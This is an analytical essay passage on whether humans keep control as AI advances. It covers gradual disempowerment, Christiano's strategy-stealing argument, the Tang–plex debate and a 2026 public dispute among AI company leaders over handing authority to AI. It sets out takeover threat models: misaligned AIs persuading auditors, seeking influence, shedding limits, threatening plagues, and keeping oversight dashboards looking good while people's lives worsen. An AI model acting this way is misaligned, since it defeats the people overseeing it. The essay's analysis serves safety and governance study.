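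The problem is therefore harder when people take longer to find out that the advice was wrong. Unlike a yearly water forecast, advice on whether to build on a forest may go unchecked for ten years, and even then people can check only its factual claims. Advice about AI may be the hardest case. If someone asks a company's AI whether the company needs stricter rules, the company has a stake in the answer, and the person may have no other adviser who understands the subject as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention the further danger that an AI with the wrong goals might use persuasion to influence its auditors.

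## Would better-equipped people keep control as AI advances?

An honest adviser can help a farm family decide what to ask of its government, but the government also needs a reason to listen. It has several now, because it depends partly on the family's taxes, its leaders want the family's votes, and it needs ordinary people to run its offices and serve in its army. In 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued that AI could remove most of these reasons without any AI breaking a rule. They used the term "gradual disempowerment" for this slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture.

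### Institutions that no longer need people

The process begins with ordinary business decisions. A company replaces staff with AI because AI is cheaper, or because rivals that have already done so are undercutting it. People lose influence as workers and then as customers, because their wages shrink and they have less to spend. A company that sells mostly to other automated companies has little reason to care what people want.

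Governments face similar incentives. A government that depends on income tax needs a healthy, educated and fairly contented workforce, but one that taxes AI profits instead can neglect its people's welfare for a long time, as some oil-rich governments do. Rulers also depend on officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order, while AI systems in the same jobs might not refuse.

People could lose control of culture in the same way. Until recently, all songs, news stories and ideologies needed people to create and spread them, which somewhat limited how much they could harm people and still survive. That limit weakens if AI produces most of what people read and hear. The changes also reinforce each other, because automated companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to win rules that favour more automation, which helps them grow further.

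Suppose citizens threaten to stop work unless the government spends $15 of every $100 it collects on clean water. If their work brings in $60 of every $100, the government will probably give way. If AI companies pay nearly all the taxes and the citizens' work brings in only $10, the government would lose less money by refusing. Excellent forecasts could help the citizens foresee that they would lose, but neither the forecasts nor a brilliant negotiator would change the outcome.

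People with no economic use aren't always powerless. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Europe's aristocrats lost most of their power as industry grew, yet many of their descendants live more comfortably than their ancestors did. But retired people benefit from hospitals and courts that the state also needs for its workers, and the aristocrats lost power to other humans. In a state that needed no workers, people would depend almost entirely on their votes and legal rights, and therefore on whether the people or machines in charge of the police respected those votes and rights.

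Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could track warning signs, such as workers' share of national income. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions or tax AI revenue to support people. Other proposals overlap heavily with decision amplification, including tools for forecasting a policy's effects, tools for bargaining, faster democratic procedures, and AI delegates that represent a person faithfully and can keep up with other AI systems.

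But Kulveit and colleagues warn that making it easier for people to exert influence will not be enough. In the strike example, the citizens could express their wishes but had no leverage. People may also use their influence to give more of it away. A town might vote, after careful study, to let an AI run its waterworks because bills would fall by a third, and a year later do the same with its schools and police. Each vote could be sensible on its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025) add that competition might force such handovers whether or not they leave people better off. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning ways to keep companies, states and culture serving people they no longer depend on.

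### Copying a rival's strategy

People who own enough might keep their influence without being useful to anyone. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers a world where some AI systems have their own goals. The assumption is that whatever such an AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can do something equivalent. The people would gain what Christiano calls flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which is useful whatever they later decide they want.

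The name comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, where an extra piece on the board never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a method.

Christiano takes an argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose people own 99 percent of the world's resources and an AI with alien goals owns 1 percent. People divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. Each group has AI helpers as capable as that AI and uses them to follow the same strategy. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so people keep about 99 percent of the influence on average.

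This is the best available answer to gradual disempowerment, at least for people who own something. It doesn't help a worker whose wages were their only claim on the economy, and it has to overcome the orangutan objection, that property means little to owners who can't defend it. It also needs several other things to be true, some of which Christiano discusses with readers of the post:

| What has to be true | How it could fail |
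|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI helpers are as capable as the rival | Nobody solves alignment, or safety makes the helpers slower |
| People want lasting influence | They spend their resources now |
| People can tell good helpers from bad ones | They give their resources to an AI that seemed a good idea at the time |
| People can use every strategy the rival uses | The rival threatens human lives, or its strategy is too subtle for people to follow |
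| Influence keeps its value until people decide how to use it | Some opportunities disappear first |

Spending matters because small differences in growth accumulate. Suppose people live on part of their income, so that their holdings grow by 10 percent a year, while the rival reinvests everything and grows by 20 percent. If people start with 99 times as much, the rival draws level after

$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.2/1.1)} \approx 53 \text{ years}.$$

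Christiano regards this kind of loss as a one-time disadvantage. Some people care mainly about the distant future and would also reinvest everything, so their holdings would keep pace with the rival's. He would therefore count only their share from the beginning. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, found this too glib, because people might on reflection wish that they had all given more weight to the long term, and by then they could have lost much of the future's potential value.

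An AI's threats are harder for people to copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a group that values many human lives, including its own, can't credibly threaten to destroy them. An AI that could survive an engineered plague might credibly threaten to release one, and people might have nothing comparable to threaten it with.

Dai's main objection is that an AI helper's deference to people conflicts with helping them compete. People make mistakes, so an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that understands the user's real goals and pursues them with superhuman skill. Rival AIs would take advantage of the difference. The user may also refuse to approve a winning strategy that is too subtle for them to understand.

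Christiano replied that users needn't choose the strategy. A user could tell an AI to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits, instead of telling it to start a car company. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier examples of deferential AI were much narrower, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Christiano then said the AI should follow the preferences people would have on reflection, partly because users may be unable to tell whether they are in control. Another commenter pointed out that people often disagree with their more reflective selves, so the actual user could well end up unhappy.

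This argument therefore doesn't fully carry over to decision amplification. To keep up with fast rivals, people may have to let agents act on predictions of what they would want, which the approach was largely meant to avoid. One compromise is to have agents defend a person's resources while the person decides how to use them. If a city's AI makes hundreds of offers a day for water rights along the river, a farm family's AI could answer them at the same speed, and the family would still decide whether to grow hay. The family would keep the decisions that depend most on its values, but it could no longer check each reply, so its safety would depend on how well somebody had aligned its AI.

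Dai adds that if strategy stealing fails or proves too difficult, it would make more sense to work on something else. Governments could agree to prevent dangerous AI, or one group could try to get far enough ahead to stop everyone else from building it.

### The same tools for reckless people

If everyone gets capable AI helpers, so do people who want to do harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to give each user better strategic advice than a team of elite human strategists. It could find loopholes, play opponents off against each other, and search huge amounts of data for blackmail material. They also fear a race to the bottom. If cutting corners on safety makes an economy grow faster, the least careful countries gain power and the others are tempted to lower their standards. Confidential AI mediators could help countries agree not to cut corners on safety.

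One reply is that some tools help defenders more than attackers. In October 2026, AI systems found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes the urgent effort to disclose the flaws so that defenders could act before criminals did. But attackers also had new tools. That month, a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

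Software gives defenders a reasonable chance, because one repair protects everyone who installs it. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and defenders have a 95 percent chance of fixing each one before an attacker finds it. They fix all 20 in time only $0.95^{20} \approx 36$ percent of the time. If AI raises the chance for each flaw to 99.9 percent, they succeed 98 percent of the time. Attackers have the same AI, but once the last flaw is gone they have nothing left to find. (In practice people keep writing new software, and many are slow to install repairs.)

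The reply is much weaker where one person can do vast harm. Suppose that a billion people have a tool, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using it to release an engineered disease. The chance that at least one of them does so within the year is

$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-9}\right)^{10^9} \approx 63\%.$$

To bring the yearly risk down to one in a thousand, defenders would have to stop about 99.9 percent of attempts. Vaccines take time to make and distribute, so defenders can't protect a billion people as quickly as a company can patch its software.

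MacAskill and Moorhouse want many people to have access to superintelligent advice, but would withhold particular dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons. Withholding it is easy with a program that only forecasts reservoir levels. It's harder with a general model that can help with almost any plan, because its developers have to decide what it will refuse, and somebody has to stop other developers from removing the refusals. Strategy stealing doesn't protect people from such weapons. A thousand careful groups can each match a reckless group's income by copying its strategy, but if that group releases a plague, copying the attack won't undo the harm.

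### Can many powers stay in balance?

In 2025, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and an AI safety researcher who goes by the name plex discussed whether a world of many powerful AI systems could remain good for people without a single authority in charge.

In plex's view, capable agents tend to steer towards situations that give them more power to steer. If some agents are far more capable than people, and no strong common principle protects people, then people gradually lose out, even if no agent plans against them. Suppose a rule requires every powerful AI to look after 100,000 conscious humans. The AI that uses the fewest resources on them has the most left for competing, so over time the AIs that provide the least care the rule allows win out.

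Tang wanted to build upwards from communities, each with an AI steward whose only goal would be to look after that community. The stewards would help people combine their wishes in the way Goertzel and Pitt suggested, and disputes would move up one level at a time. Tang argued that moral questions are much easier to answer for a community than for the whole universe, and that communities could practise on existing AI, such as social media recommendation systems, before attempting anything more powerful.

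But plex doubted that the stewards would stay limited. A capable system with some control over its own development tends to seek more influence, and a community that removed its steward's limits could overpower the rest. Hiding such a move might also be much easier than detecting it. Tang suggested public dashboards to show when AI was acting against people's preferences. While plex thought these might help for a while, a sufficiently capable AI could learn to keep the measurements looking good while people's lives got worse.

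They also disagreed about whether the world could forbid unlimited systems. Tang compared them to Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. According to plex, Freon was easy to give up because it had decent substitutes, whereas unlimited AI would earn more than limited AI, and nobody has ever held back a technology of such economic and strategic importance. Tang replied that the substitutes weren't ready for use at scale when governments agreed to phase out Freon, and that the deadline forced companies to develop them.

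Tang is right that a treaty can come before the alternatives, but the treaty still has to make cheating unprofitable. Governments had plenty of time to punish a company for selling a banned refrigerant before it could become powerful enough to ignore them, but with AI they might have only months. That favours limits on things that are hard to hide, such as Aguirre's limits on computing power, over promises about how each steward will behave.

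By the end, Tang and plex agreed on more than their starting positions suggested. Both wanted a stable top-level arrangement that stops the worst acts and otherwise leaves people plenty of freedom. In plex's terms, even a group of independent AIs counts as a kind of singleton if they would all unite against any member that did something terrible. So a world of many powers also needs common enforcement, and people who reject a single ruler still have to say who would enforce the rules and what the rules would forbid.

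They also agreed that it would be a success if people coordinated well enough to notice that the next step in AI was unsafe and stop. Decision amplification could help greatly with this, because stopping requires shared forecasts and an agreement that rivals can trust. Although plex still expected that strong agents would first require a general theory of alignment, plex considered Tang's work among the most useful approaches because better coordination might help people find that theory.

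### Building the tools in time

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should build such tools before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does so much research that technology advances by a century in a decade or less. They estimate that AI's total thinking is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. They expect research to accelerate sharply once the two totals are similar.

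To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. People and their institutions don't speed up with their machines, so for them it would be as if technology advanced at its usual rate while everybody was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

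MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some of these problems, such as finding new drugs, can be left for an aligned superintelligence to solve, but not those that arrive earlier. A small group might use less advanced AI to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence when it came. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. A country might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of everything, but the winner would have no reason to offer that deal afterwards.

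They therefore recommend starting now on tools that check claims in real time, and on AI forecasters, AI policy advisers and AI tutors that keep politicians informed. Officials also need permission to use these tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. If technology advanced ten times faster, and a legislature took three years to buy, test and learn to use a forecasting tool, 30 years' worth of new technology would arrive in the meantime.

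The tools may already be late. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic told reporters that in September 2026 Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code and was speeding up work on its own successor. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people won't recognise an intelligence explosion that builds in modest steps. They suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that it has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

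The tools could also speed up AI development itself, since an AI company can use a good forecasting or planning tool as easily as a ministry can. Suppose developers need 36 months to build a dangerous system and governments need 40 months to agree on rules for it. If better tools make both 20 percent faster, the system arrives after 30 months and the rules arrive too late, after a little over 33. If the tools make governments 20 percent faster but developers only 5 percent faster, the rules arrive about a month before the system. Who gains most from the tools therefore matters more than how good they are, and a tool for mediating treaty talks seems a safer investment than a general research planner.

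MacAskill and Moorhouse would also slow the explosion, for instance by requiring safety tests before release. They suggest that starting it earlier could help too, by spreading the change over a longer period so that the fastest part is less extreme. But if an early start doesn't slow the fastest part, it only leaves people less time to prepare.

### The dispute of November 2026

All of this assumes that people want to keep control. In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about whether people should. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a big AI laboratory who expected a superintelligent and, with luck, benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. The employee didn't prefer this, but saw no other option once superintelligence existed and was more afraid that everyone would die. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures,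 calls this expectation the "silent consensus". In a lecture at Harvard, Ball said people in the industry share it because they think AI rule is inevitable, and urged the audience to reject it.

Mills (2026) reported for Axios on November 25, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees believed humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars. They consider it irrational or even unethical to keep people in charge once the evidence shows that AI prevents disasters better than any person. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge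 even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives disagreed. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

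Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that rule by AI, like autocracy, would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks that in many cases it is clearly desirable for AI to complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also quotes him accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

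Both sides, then, publicly reject rule by AI while selling products that automate more and more work. The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it doesn't protect people from gradual disempowerment. An AI that decides which tax return to audit or which suspect the police should watch completes a task each time, and an AI that makes all such decisions does much of the work of government. It may be more useful to ask whether people could take a job back. A city that dislikes its self-driving taxis can hire human drivers again, but a country might be unable to replace the AI in its courts, tax office and army, because few people would still know how to do the work and the AI would control the means of resisting.

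The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that people could lose control without anyone choosing it. He fears that within 5 to 20 years, people might no longer understand finance, politics or science, even if elections went on as before. Good advisers could delay this by explaining what is happening, but only as long as people can follow the explanations.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on November 30, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This addresses plex's worry more directly than a promise of human control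 does, since a smaller gap would make it easier for people to check what AI does and resist it. But the agreement would have to include every company able to exceed the limit. The companies would also need a way to measure the gap when the same AI can be far ahead of people at mathematics and behind them at judging a philosophical argument.
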